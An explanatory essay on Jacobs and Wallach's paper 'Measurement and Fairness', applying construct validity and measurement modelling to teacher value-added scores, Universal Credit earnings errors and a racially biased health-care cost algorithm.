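# Jacobs and Wallach's "Measurement and Fairness" and construct validity in AI

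## Constructs and the models used to measure them

*Measurement and Fairness* is a paper by Abigail Jacobs, of the University of Michigan, and Hanna Wallach, of Microsoft Research. They posted it in December 2019 and published it in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They argue that many unfair outcomes of computer systems come from a mismatch between what a system measures and what its makers say it measures. To find such mismatches, they borrow methods from the quantitative social sciences, which have dealt for more than a century with things nobody can observe directly.

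Social scientists use the term "constructs" for abstractions such as intelligence, socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending. An operationalization is the procedure or formula that turns a construct into something measurable. It often relies on a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct, as income may stand in for status. A measurement model is the statistical form of the same step. It represents the construct as a latent (unobserved) variable and uses equations to link it to observable data. Jacobs and Wallach count even a bare proxy as a measurement model. Someone who writes "status equals income" has specified a model that makes a strong assumption, even if they don't realize it.

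Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists often don't notice when they merge a construct with its measure, because measurement modelling plays almost no part in their discipline. Computer scientists judge a model mainly by out-of-sample prediction, or how well it predicts data not used in training. This test treats the recorded outcome as the truth. If a dataset column is labelled "risk" but records something else, a model can predict the column very well and its score won't reveal the problem. Jacobs and Wallach call this habit widespread, but they don't give a figure for how common it is.

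### Height and its errors

Jacobs and Wallach's first worked example is height. Measuring it requires deciding what counts, though hardly anyone thinks of height as needing a model. Hair and shoes usually don't count toward a person's height, but they matter to someone designing a doorway. For a wheelchair user, sitting height may be more useful.

Once the definition is fixed, each reading is the true height plus an error:

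$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Here $h$ is the latent variable, $\hat{h}_n$ is the $n$th reading, and $\epsilon_n$ is whatever the angle of the ruler, the coarseness of its marks and the person holding it have added or taken away. The average of $N$ readings is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat{h}_n = h + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\epsilon_n$$

Jacobs and Wallach assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a small variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors are also independent, the average of $N$ readings has variance $\sigma^2/N$, so it approaches the true height $h$ as $N$ grows. This result requires the errors to have mean zero, but they need not be normally distributed. A ruler missing its first centimetre, for example, adds a centimetre to every reading, so the average converges to $h$ plus one centimetre.

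Self-reported heights on dating websites contain errors that are related to gender. In a study that Jacobs and Wallach cite, researchers measured the heights of 40 men and 40 women who had online dating profiles. The men's profiles overstated their height by about half an inch on average, and the women's by less than a fifth of an inch. Averaging such profiles would therefore overstate the height gap between the sexes by about a third of an inch, however many profiles were included. Jacobs and Wallach also say that men exaggerate more often than women, but the study supports this less strongly. It found that 55.3% of the men and 41.5% of the women misstated their height by more than half an inch, a difference that was not statistically significant in so small a sample. The difference in average overstatement was significant, and it is enough for their argument because it links the error to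 gender.

### Income as a stand-in for status

Height can at least be checked with a tape measure, but there is no such instrument for socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Jacobs and Wallach use the borrowed term "representational" for measurements of height, because the numbers represent physical objects and the relations between them. They call measurements of socioeconomic status "pragmatic", another borrowed term, because researchers design them to capture certain aspects of a phenomenon for a certain purpose.

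Suppose a system uses recorded income as its measure of status. Write $s$ for status, $i$ for actual income and $\hat{i}$ for income as it appears in the records. The formula $s = \hat{i}$ looks like a single assumption, but it contains two:

- $s = i$, a claim about the construct: status is nothing but income.
- $\hat{i} = i$, a claim about measurement error: the records contain none.

Both assumptions are optional. A modeller could instead assume that income grows with the square of status, as in $i = 4s^2$, or that income varies randomly around status, as in $i \sim \mathcal{N}(s, \sigma^2)$. Writing the assumptions out separately matters because they need different fixes. Better payroll data can correct errors in recorded income, but correcting how the model relates income to status requires a better theory of status.

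The claim about error failed on its own in Universal Credit, the British benefit that merged six older ones into a single monthly payment. The system had to measure only a claimant's monthly earnings, not their status. It added up the wages that arrived within a one-month assessment window, whose dates depended on when the person had applied. According to a Human Rights Watch report quoted by Computer Weekly, the government's data gave the amount and date of each payment but not the period of work it covered. If a claimant who earns £1,000 a month is paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, and both dates fall in one window, the system records monthly earnings of £2,000 and cuts the May benefit payment to match. In the notation above, $i$ is £1,000 and $\hat{i}$ is £2,000, so the error is as large as the monthly wage.

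These errors come close to passing the test that the dating profiles failed. For someone on a steady monthly wage, an assessment period that includes two payments leaves another with none, so the errors roughly cancel over a year. Such errors do no harm when someone uses the average, but here each reading set a payment, and people had rent due every month. *UK: Automated Benefits System Failing People in Need* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) described a father of three whose benefit fell by nearly £600 in October 2019 and who turned to a food bank. Proposed remedies included shorter assessment periods and averaging earnings over longer ones. In June 2020 an appeal court ordered the government to correct the effect on people with regular monthly salaries. The ruling did not help people paid weekly, fortnightly or every four weeks.

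### Where the ideas come from

Jacobs and Wallach do not present this framework as new, and they expect social scientists to wonder why the paper was needed. Its central idea goes back to 1955, when Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Cronbach and Meehl wanted a way to defend a test when no outside standard is good enough to settle what it measures. In one of their examples, an experimenter operationalizes hunger as hours since the animal was last fed. A theorist who defines hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept the two as equal, because that measure doesn't account for how much energy the animal has spent.

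They also thought that a measure could become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People trusted the thermometer at first because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why. By then, nobody would have corrected a thermometer reading to match how hot something felt.

Three later writers supplied other parts of the framework. Jacobs and Wallach draw on the psychologist Jane Loevinger's 1957 monograph on objective tests for the view that validity, the extent to which measurements are meaningful and useful as measurements of their construct, is always a matter of degree. Samuel Messick, who worked on educational testing, treated validity as a property of what scores mean and imply rather than of the test itself, and he included the consequences of using a test when assessing validity.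 Jacobs and Wallach take their statistical definition of a measurement model from the political scientist Simon Jackman's 2008 handbook chapter on measurement.

### Cause or composite

In the height example, the person's true height influences the readings. Applied to socioeconomic status, the same model implies that status produces a person's income, schooling and job. This seems backwards, because it is more natural to say that status consists of such things. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, name socioeconomic status among the cases where the usual assumption, that a construct influences its measurements, becomes questionable. They trace the doubt to the sociologist Hubert Blalock in the 1960s, and credit a 1991 article by Bollen and Richard Lennox with making it widely known.

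The two pictures have different equations. If a latent variable $\eta$ causes its indicators (the observable quantities $y_1, y_2, \dots$), each indicator has its own equation, with a loading $\lambda_j$ for the strength of the effect and an error:

$$y_j = \lambda_j \eta + \epsilon_j$$

A composite $C$ has one equation, in which the observable parts $x_1, \dots, x_Q$ stand on the other side and weights $w_1, \dots, w_Q$ combine them:

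$$C = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_Q x_Q$$

The composite has no error term because its parts determine it completely. Bollen and Bauldry insist on a further case between these, in which observable events cause a latent variable without fully determining it. For instance, divorce and a change of job add to a person's exposure to stress, but so do other things.

The direction of the arrow between a construct and its indicators determines whether the indicators should correlate. If a common cause drives two indicators and their errors are independent, their correlation on a standardized scale is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Good indicators of a common cause must therefore correlate, and a researcher who finds that they don't has reason to worry. The parts of a composite may correlate positively, negatively or not at all, as Avila, Stinson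 and colleagues (2015) point out in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, using status as their example. A rise in income raises status even if the other parts of status stay the same.

The Apgar score is a clearer example. Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022) use it in *Should indicators be correlated?* to make the same point about measures of health care quality. Doctors and midwives add up scores for five signs in a newborn: heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. It would make no sense to drop breathing because it correlated poorly with the other signs.

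The statistical habit of discarding items that do not correlate can ruin a composite, because removing a part changes what the number means. When indicators share a common cause, each works much like another reading of a ruler, and dropping one loses some precision. The two views also identify different problems with using income to measure status. On the causal view, income is a single noisy reading, and adding indicators would reduce the noise. On the composite view, using income alone gives wealth, education and occupation zero weight.

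Jacobs and Wallach's definition of a measurement model requires only a link between the construct and the data, so it covers both models in which the construct causes the data and models in which the data make up the construct. Their framework leaves out the check that is most misleading for composites, whether the inputs correlate with one another, though their reason was that they found no case of harm it would probably have exposed. They do not list the direction of the link among the assumptions that a modeller must state, but they should.

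Not everyone accepts that composites measure anything. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, compares them to a survey question that asks for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. Survey designers would split such a question up, and adding three separate answers together afterwards brings the muddle back. The weights do not cure it, because the spread of each part matters too. For two parts,

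$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = w_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1) + w_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2) + 2w_1w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$$

If a composite gives equal weights to income in pounds and schooling in years, it will depend almost entirely on income, because the income figures vary far more. Edwards also warns against inferring that a construct is a composite from low correlations among its indicators, since badly written indicators of a common cause also correlate weakly.

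His most technical complaint, and perhaps the most damaging for status, is that data on the parts alone cannot determine the weights. A researcher must either choose them by convention or estimate them from something the composite is supposed to affect, in which case the choice of effect shapes the composite. Larroulet Philippi (2026), in *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, takes up an example from earlier critics. The weights that best predict life expectancy need not resemble those that best predict happiness, so two studies may use the word "status" for different quantities. Larroulet Philippi proposes accepting this openly and tailoring each composite to one stated outcome, much as a biologist might weight an animal's traits by how well they predict survival. This suits a score with a definite purpose but works less well for status because, as Larroulet Philippi concedes, no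 single outcome is the obvious one to choose.

The data may also fail to show which kind of construct a researcher has. In *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, Brauer, Day and Graham (2026) add a third possibility to cause and composite. They call it measurement fiction, a label for things that go together without a unified cause. They argue that status could be any of the three, and that the standard statistical checks cannot reliably tell them apart. When they ran increasingly strict tests on survey measures of self-control from 30 countries, they could rule out a single underlying trait but could not tell a composite from a fiction.

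This reflects an older dispute over whether a construct must be real to be measured. Edwards links the causal picture to realism, since only something that exists can cause a test score, and the composite picture to the view that constructs are elements of theoretical language. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues took the realist side in 2004, arguing that a test cannot be valid for an attribute that does not exist. Realists often argue that if a score predicts many things well, a real attribute seems the best explanation. But a score that reflects several correlated causes could predict just as well. The testing theorist Michael Kane requires only good reasons for the proposed interpretation or use of the scores. By that standard, a firm's customer satisfaction survey can be sound even if the firm has no theory of what satisfaction is.

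Jacobs and Wallach can mostly avoid the question of whether socioeconomic status exists in the world, because they look for mismatches between a theoretical understanding of a construct and its operationalization, and people can have an understanding of status even if it doesn't exist in that sense. Error is harder to define for status than for height. A height reading can differ from the true height by two centimetres. If status is a composite, the records of income or schooling can still be wrong, but there may be no true status, independent of the choice of parts and weights, to compare the final number with.

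## Testing a measure for reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach set out eight tests for a measure, one of reliability and seven of validity. Their fullest example is the value-added model, a kind of formula many American school districts have used to rate teachers by their students' test results. Corcoran (2010), in *Can Teachers be Evaluated by their Students' Test Scores*, defines a teacher's value-added as the teacher's own contribution to students' academic progress, apart from every other influence. In Corcoran's hypothetical example, one class averages 42 on a state test and another 75, but the lower-scoring class has gained ten points since the year before and the higher-scoring one only four. Comparing gains removes many of the differences students brought with them, but not other influences during the year, such as a family crisis or a disruptive classmate.

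The best-known of these models is the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which the software company SAS sells. In simplified form, its main equation for a student's score in one subject is

$$y = \mu + \sum_t w_t \tau_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the district average, $\tau_t$ is the effect of teacher $t$, and $w_t$ is teacher $t$'s share of that year's teaching in the subject. The sum runs over the student's present and past teachers. The recorded score also contains a random error. Nobody observes the teacher effects, so the software estimates them from many students' scores. It treats each teacher as average until there is enough evidence in the data to move the estimate up or down.

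Take some invented numbers. The district average in fifth-grade maths is 60, and a student's only fourth-grade maths teacher had an effect of +3. In fifth grade, a teacher with an effect of +4 gives three quarters of the lessons and a teacher with an effect of −4 gives the rest. The student's expected score is

$$60 + 1(3) + 0.75(4) + 0.25(-4) = 65$$

Suppose a private tutor adds five points to a student's score. The equation has no term for tutors. One student's extra points may count as random error, but if half the class has such a tutor, the class average rises by 2.5 points and the teachers will get credit for some of that increase.

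### Repeating the measurement

Test-retest reliability is the extent to which measurements stay the same over time, assuming that the construct has not changed. A reliable measure can still be invalid. The ruler with a missing centimetre, for example, gives the same wrong length every time.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate a failure with Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. In *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief* (2012), Clifford adds that he taught the same grade and curriculum at the same school in both years, and that a class he co-taught in the second year earned him a 56. The scores came from the city's own Teacher Data Reports, not EVAAS, and the model behind those reports adjusted for students' race, gender and income. According to WNYC's *City Teacher Data Reports Are Released* (2012), a teacher's score could on average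 be off by 35 points in maths and 53 in English.

Real improvement could in principle explain a change in a teacher's scores between years, but not a gap between scores from the same year. An entry in the AI Incident Database describes another New York teacher, who scored 97 for sixth-grade maths and 6 for seventh-grade maths in the same year.

To see how common such swings should be, suppose that each year's score is a stable part $\theta$ plus independent noise $\epsilon$ of constant variance. The correlation between two years is then

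$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

which is the share of the variation that is stable. Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models*, reviewed 75 articles and found wide agreement that this correlation lies between 0.18 and 0.64, depending on the study. If scores follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.18 implies that about one in fifty teachers at the 6th percentile will reach the 96th or higher a year later. With a correlation of 0.64, fewer than one in 5,000 will. Clifford's case therefore shows that a huge swing can happen, but says little about how often.

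The best evidence on EVAAS itself comes from Houston. In *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)*, Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger (2020) analysed the results of more than 1,700 teachers there and found the model about as reliable as its competitors. They had described the results earlier in *All Sizzle and No Steak* (Kappan, 2017). The correlation between years was moderate, and more than 65% of teachers moved by at least two rating categories from one year to the next. If that figure counts every teacher who made such a jump at least once in the three years of data, assigning teachers at random to five equal categories each year would have produced 72%. The comparison is rough because the real categories may have differed in size, but it supports the complaint about instability better than Clifford's story does.

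Scholars mostly accept these numbers but disagree about how they should be used. Some scholars in the review by Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues consider the scores stable enough to be one factor in personnel decisions. Konstantopoulos (2014) found them about as stable as estimates used for high-stakes decisions in health care and sport, but still argued against using value-added models in their current form for such decisions. Others point to the remaining errors. Schochet and Chiang (2013) calculated that even with three years of data, a system would wrongly flag ordinary teachers, and miss teachers it should flag, about 26% of the time.

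More years of data reduce noise but not stable bias. If a model underrates teachers of disadvantaged students and the same teachers get such students every year, their scores will be consistently low.

### Looking at the results and at the formula

Face validity is the extent to which measurements look plausible. Jacobs and Wallach call it a "sniff test" and regard it as necessary but subjective. They say EVAAS partly fails this test because its scores vary so much between years. That variation is already evidence of poor reliability, so it shouldn't count against the model again. A single year's scores could still look plausible.

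Content validity concerns whether the operationalization itself captures the whole substance of the construct. A formula with an obvious omission can still produce plausible scores. Jacobs and Wallach divide content validity into three parts.

*Contestedness* concerns whether people understand the construct in several, perhaps conflicting, ways. If they do, the modeller must say which understanding the measure follows. Jacobs and Wallach treat teacher effectiveness as relatively uncontested, unlike fairness, but it seems more contested than they suggest. In research that Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues review, Harris and coauthors found that school principals judged teachers on more than their contribution to test scores. Harris and coauthors proposed treating "teacher quality" and "teacher effectiveness" as separate constructs, which need not correlate highly. On that view, a gap between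 a principal's opinion and a value-added score may not mean that either is wrong.

*Substantive validity* requires the measure to include the observable properties thought to be related to the construct, and only those. EVAAS includes test scores and nothing else about teaching. Papay (2011) found that switching tests changed teachers' value-added estimates far more than switching between versions of the model did, and that in one district, switching tests would have changed the average teacher's pay by $2,178. A later study by Backes and coauthors found the estimates more robust to a change of test than Papay did.

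*Structural validity* concerns how a model combines its data, which it can do wrongly even when it uses all the right data. EVAAS adds teachers' effects together, so it cannot represent how a fourth-grade teacher's good work makes the fifth-grade teacher's lessons more productive. Reardon and Raudenbush (2009) listed six assumptions needed to treat value-added scores as causal effects, including that a student's result does not depend on who else is in the class. They concluded that few, if any, were plausible.

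### Comparing with other measures

Convergent validity is the extent to which measurements correlate with other measurements of the same construct, taken from models whose validity is already established. Unlike content validity, which concerns the measure's own formula, it depends on comparison with other measures. A new measure should differ from established ones, since an exact match would probably make it unnecessary, but only slightly and for good reasons.

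Jacobs and Wallach use the case of Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, D.C., who received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. The research firm Mathematica designed the city's models (*Value-Added Assessment System for DC Schools and Teachers*), so hers was not an EVAAS score either. Loewus (2012), in *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense*, gives a likely reason for the mismatch. More than half of Wysocki's students came from a school under investigation for suspicious erasures on its tests. If someone there had inflated their earlier scores, the model would have predicted scores that were too high, and the shortfall would have lowered her rating. The district fired her and upheld the decision on appeal. The official who had created the evaluation system replied that such gaps between scores and observations were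 "quite rare" and did not necessarily mean that anything was wrong.

Some errors in Washington were simple mistakes in arithmetic. Education Week's *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (2014) reported that miscalculations by Mathematica had given 22 teachers too low a rating and 22 too high a rating, out of 440 whose evaluations relied on value-added scores. The district had fired one of them. Such mistakes can occur even in a model with excellent validity.

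Jacobs and Wallach say that EVAAS lacks convergent validity, citing *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System* (Amrein-Beardsley, 2008). But Amrein-Beardsley complained that nobody had yet made the necessary comparisons. The Houston study made them later. *All Sizzle and No Steak* reports a positive, statistically significant but fairly weak correlation between teachers' EVAAS scores and their supervisors' observation ratings, no stronger than other researchers had found for other models, so it is fairer to call EVAAS's convergent validity weak than to say it is lacking.

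A weak correlation also doesn't show which measure is at fault. Grissom and Bartanen (2021), in *Investigating Race and Gender Biases in High-Stakes Teacher Observations*, studied six years of observation ratings in Tennessee. White teachers outscored Black teachers by 0.15 standard deviations, and women outscored men by 0.32. The gaps remained after they accounted for other measures of effectiveness, including value-added. They interpret this as consistent with bias in the observations. So observation ratings, which value-added scores are usually compared against, have not passed the tests of validity that a comparison measure must pass under the definition of convergent validity.

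Noise in the yardstick matters too. Jacobs and Wallach leave out inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters agree about the same case, because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. This is reasonable for EVAAS, which uses no raters, but classroom observation depends on them. If the errors in two measures are independent, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X \rho_Y}$$

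where $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are their reliabilities. With an invented true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, researchers would observe about 0.27. Disagreement among observers could thus account for some of the weakness in Houston.

Strong agreement can mislead as well. NCTQ, the National Council on Teacher Quality, describes a study in which teachers with high-performing students tended to earn higher observation ratings. Value-added scores may have the same flaw. Let $T$ stand for effectiveness and $S$ for how well a teacher's students already perform, and suppose that both measures respond to both:

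$$X = a_1T + b_1S + e_1, \qquad Y = a_2T + b_2S + e_2$$

If $T$, $S$ and the errors are independent, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = a_1a_2\mathrm{Var}(T) + b_1b_2\mathrm{Var}(S)$$

The two measures will correlate through $S$ even if $a_1$ is zero and the value-added score therefore contains no information about effectiveness. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about risk scores for defendants that all count arrests as crimes.

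Researchers can test for this kind of contamination by checking discriminant validity, which requires that measurements of one construct correlate with measurements of another only as far as the constructs themselves are related. In Houston, teachers had higher EVAAS scores in schools with fewer students who were poor, from racial minorities, learning English or in special education. Maths teachers also outscored teachers of other subjects. Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger conclude that EVAAS may be more biased by school composition than other models, although its sellers had advertised it as unaffected by students' backgrounds.

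The pattern could arise without bias, since better teachers may work in more advantaged schools. Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger acknowledge this possibility but think bias more likely, and Jacobs and Wallach agree with them. The correlations alone don't justify their confidence, because Corcoran cites several studies that found lower teacher quality in poor and racially isolated schools. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence about how students end up with particular teachers. For value-added models generally, Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues counted eight articles with evidence that the models are unbiased and 16 with evidence of bias. Some researchers appear on both lists, because a model can be biased under some conditions but not others.

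### Predicting what the model has not seen

A measure has predictive validity to the extent that it predicts other things thought to be related to the construct but not included in the operationalization. For example, a researcher might test a measure of teacher effectiveness by comparing it with students' later earnings. Testing the measure's convergent validity would instead involve comparing it with another measure of teacher effectiveness.

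Predictive validity also differs from out-of-sample prediction. Suppose a modeller fits EVAAS on some students' test scores and predicts the scores of others. Good predictions show that the equation has found a pattern in test scores, but not whether test scores capture effective teaching, because the same proxy is on both sides of the comparison. Most findings that one year's value-added predicts the next year's value-added or test results have this limit. Predictive validity requires a different kind of outcome, though it need not come later in time. A teacher's years of experience would work, provided that the model doesn't use them.

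The most important evidence in favour of value-added scores is of this kind. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) linked school records to tax data and found that students of teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to attend college, were less likely to become teenage parents and earned more as adults. They estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise the present value of a classroom's lifetime income by about $250,000. Jacobs and Wallach do not discuss this work, which is a serious omission because it counters the suspicion that the scores measure only test preparation.

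It has been challenged. Jesse Rothstein (2010) found that fifth-grade teachers' scores predicted their students' *fourth*-grade results as well as their fifth-grade ones. Teachers can't affect their students' results from the year before, so this suggests that schools sort students into classes in ways the models don't account for. Rothstein and Chetty's team were still debating this in print in 2017.

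Even if Chetty and his coauthors are right, their result concerns averages over many teachers, where much of the random error cancels. It doesn't show that one teacher's score in one year is reliable. A measure can be useful for estimating what better teaching is worth and still be too noisy to determine whether Clifford taught well in 2009.

Hypothesis validity is the extent to which measurements support substantively interesting hypotheses about the construct. Jacobs and Wallach admit that it isn't clearly separate from predictive validity, and that some traditions merge the two. They differ in how much the relationship matters to theory. Jacobs and Wallach think it extremely unlikely that such variable scores would support most interesting hypotheses about teacher effectiveness. One counterexample comes from Houston, where teachers with less than two years' experience had significantly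 lower EVAAS scores, as one would expect if teachers learn on the job. Noise weakens relationships like this one, but a large sample can still reveal them.

Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues rated how each article's authors presented their evidence, from 1 for challenging the use of value-added models in teacher evaluation to 5 for supporting it. The overall mean was 2.08, or 2.68 when more heavily cited articles counted for more. Only evidence on relations to other variables, which includes Chetty's results, averaged above the neutral 3, and only with that weighting, at 3.42. Evidence on precision and stability averaged 2.12. The ratings reflect what authors thought of their own findings, not how good the findings were, and the review's lead author is a longstanding critic of EVAAS.

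Jacobs and Wallach's verdict holds as a warning against judging individual teachers by these scores, but not as a claim that the scores contain almost no information about teaching.

### Consequences, and what validity belongs to

Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measurements, including effects on society. Unlike predictive validity, it cannot be assessed on scores that nobody acts on. Houston dismissed 221 teachers in 2011 over their contribution to student achievement. According to *All Sizzle and No Steak*, the district's students made no overall gains relative to comparable Texan students between 2012 and 2015, and the school board later dropped EVAAS. Jacobs and Wallach also report that schools manipulated their scores and that teachers narrowed their lessons to the test. They say that both Clifford and Wysocki lost their jobs, but Clifford was still teaching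 when he wrote about his scores in 2012.

Some consequences were good, at least by the districts' standards. According to the University of Virginia's Batten School, a study by James, Dee and Wyckoff of Washington's teacher evaluation system found that teachers whose rating put them at risk of dismissal were about 11 percentage points less likely to return the next year than otherwise similar teachers. Those who stayed improved, but if they improved only on the system's own ratings, that finding depends on whether the ratings are valid.

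The same score can therefore be adequate for one purpose and poor for another, so many testing theorists, including Messick and Kane, attach validity to an interpretation or use of scores and not to the measure. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American profession's main guidelines, take the same position. They treat validity as a single concept supported by five sources of evidence, whereas Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects. Kane asks users to first state every claim that links the score to the decision, because those claims determine which evidence they need. Comparing the test gains of a teacher's students with the average requires little evidence, but deciding to dismiss the teacher also requires evidence that the teacher caused the result, that it would recur and that the test covers what matters.

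Jacobs and Wallach fall somewhere between these positions. They usually speak of the validity of measurements, but they also say that people should not use measurements where the consequences would compromise their values. Kane's approach is more demanding and suits value-added scores better, because researchers, principals and personnel offices use the same numbers so differently. Its drawback is that nobody can validate a measure once and for all.

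The dispute over consequences is sharper. Messick argued that the consequences of using a measure are part of its validity because a measure both reflects and shapes how people understand a construct. Borsboom and his coauthors disagreed. They required only that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. In their view, whether anyone should use the test is an important but separate question, so a thermometer would still be valid if an employer used its readings to cut workers' pay.

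This separation allows a critic to say that a score is accurate but its use is unjust. But some consequences affect validity under either account. When teachers drill students for a test, or schools alter answer sheets, scores rise without better teaching, which weakens the causal link that Borsboom requires. If the suspicions about Wysocki's students were correct, pressure to raise scores in one school had distorted the measurement of a teacher in another.

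## How a mismatch leads to unfair treatment

A noisy score can wrong any teacher. Jacobs and Wallach are mainly concerned with errors that fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Their explanation of how this happens comes down to four claims:

1. Systems act on proxies, because nobody can observe the constructs that matter to the decision.
2. A proxy can depart from its construct by different amounts for different groups.
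3. Decisions based on the proxy then burden one group more than another.
4. Tests of the proxy could have revealed this before anyone used the system.

Proxies are common. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of a British system for detecting welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes, as its proxy. Investigators later found that the system's errors varied with traits such as age and disability.

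Some unfairness has causes other than a mismatch. A face recognition system that learned from too few photographs of Black people can perform worse on them, even if its makers labelled every photograph correctly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats a shortage of data about a group and biased labels as separate problems. Jacobs and Wallach attribute "many" harms to mismatches, not all, and don't estimate the share.

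### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to choose candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th.

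The programme was meant for patients who most needed care, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

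The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that possible causes include distrust of doctors, doctors' biases, and obstacles to getting care such as transport and work.

A simplified model shows how this affects the scores. Let $H$ be a patient's need and $C$ the cost of their care. Suppose that $C = aH$ for white patients and $C = aH - d$ for Black patients, where $d$ is the shortfall in spending. If a Black and a white patient both have a predicted cost of $c$, their needs are

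$$H_{\text{white}} = \frac{c}{a}, \qquad H_{\text{Black}} = \frac{c+d}{a}$$

The Black patient is therefore sicker by $d/a$ conditions. If each condition added $2,000 to costs (an invented figure) and the shortfall were $1,800, the difference would be 0.9 conditions. This difference remains even if the software predicts every patient's cost perfectly.

It also explains why an ordinary fairness check missed the problem. A score $R$ is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. For cost, this means

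$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[C \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But comparing the patients' health instead of their costs showed a large gap between the two groups.

Simply comparing average costs or selection rates by race would have been misleading too. Black patients' care cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker. Only 18% of the selected patients were Black, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a warning sign. But Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so the software was selecting them at a higher rate than white patients, as expected given their worse health. Their share was too low only in relation to their need, and detecting that required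 data on health.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the burden in two ways that are easy to confuse, one of which was a simulation. Starting from the software's ranking, they replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no software could have had in advance.

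The other was an experiment with new models, all trained in the same way on the hospital's data but to predict different outcomes. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This experiment is the better guide to what changing the proxy can achieve. The model that predicted chronic conditions was modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model.

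The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced one measure of the bias by 84%.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

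Whether cost was the wrong thing to predict depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice if the aim is partly to save money, but they object that such programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises and even increase some other kinds of spending. Need is also an imperfect target, because the hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. A very sick patient whom extra appointments cannot help would be an exception. The number of chronic conditions is therefore still a proxy, though a much better one than cost.

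### Whether a test would have found it

Other researchers had already exposed this problem when Jacobs and Wallach wrote about it. Their analysis shows that tests of validity can describe a known failure, which is easier than finding an unknown one. Still, their claim that the harm was foreseeable is plausible, because researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, and the hospital already held the health records needed for the check.

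The Society of Actuaries had compared the industry's ten most widely used products, including this one, but it judged them by how well they predicted cost and did not compare their scores with a separate measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical software before use, includes that comparison. The measure of need must be independent of the outcome the software learned to predict, and a clinician must be able to defend it. The scores should have a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with need, and no group's scores should be more than ten percentage points too high or too low. These targets are only diagnostic, because the result depends on the measure of need chosen, and software that misses them can still pass the framework's overall check.

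Coston proposes a more general test for use before deployment. It checks whether a system predicts an acceptable outcome, such as grades, better than one it should not predict, such as race. A law school admissions model passed the test for gender but not for race.

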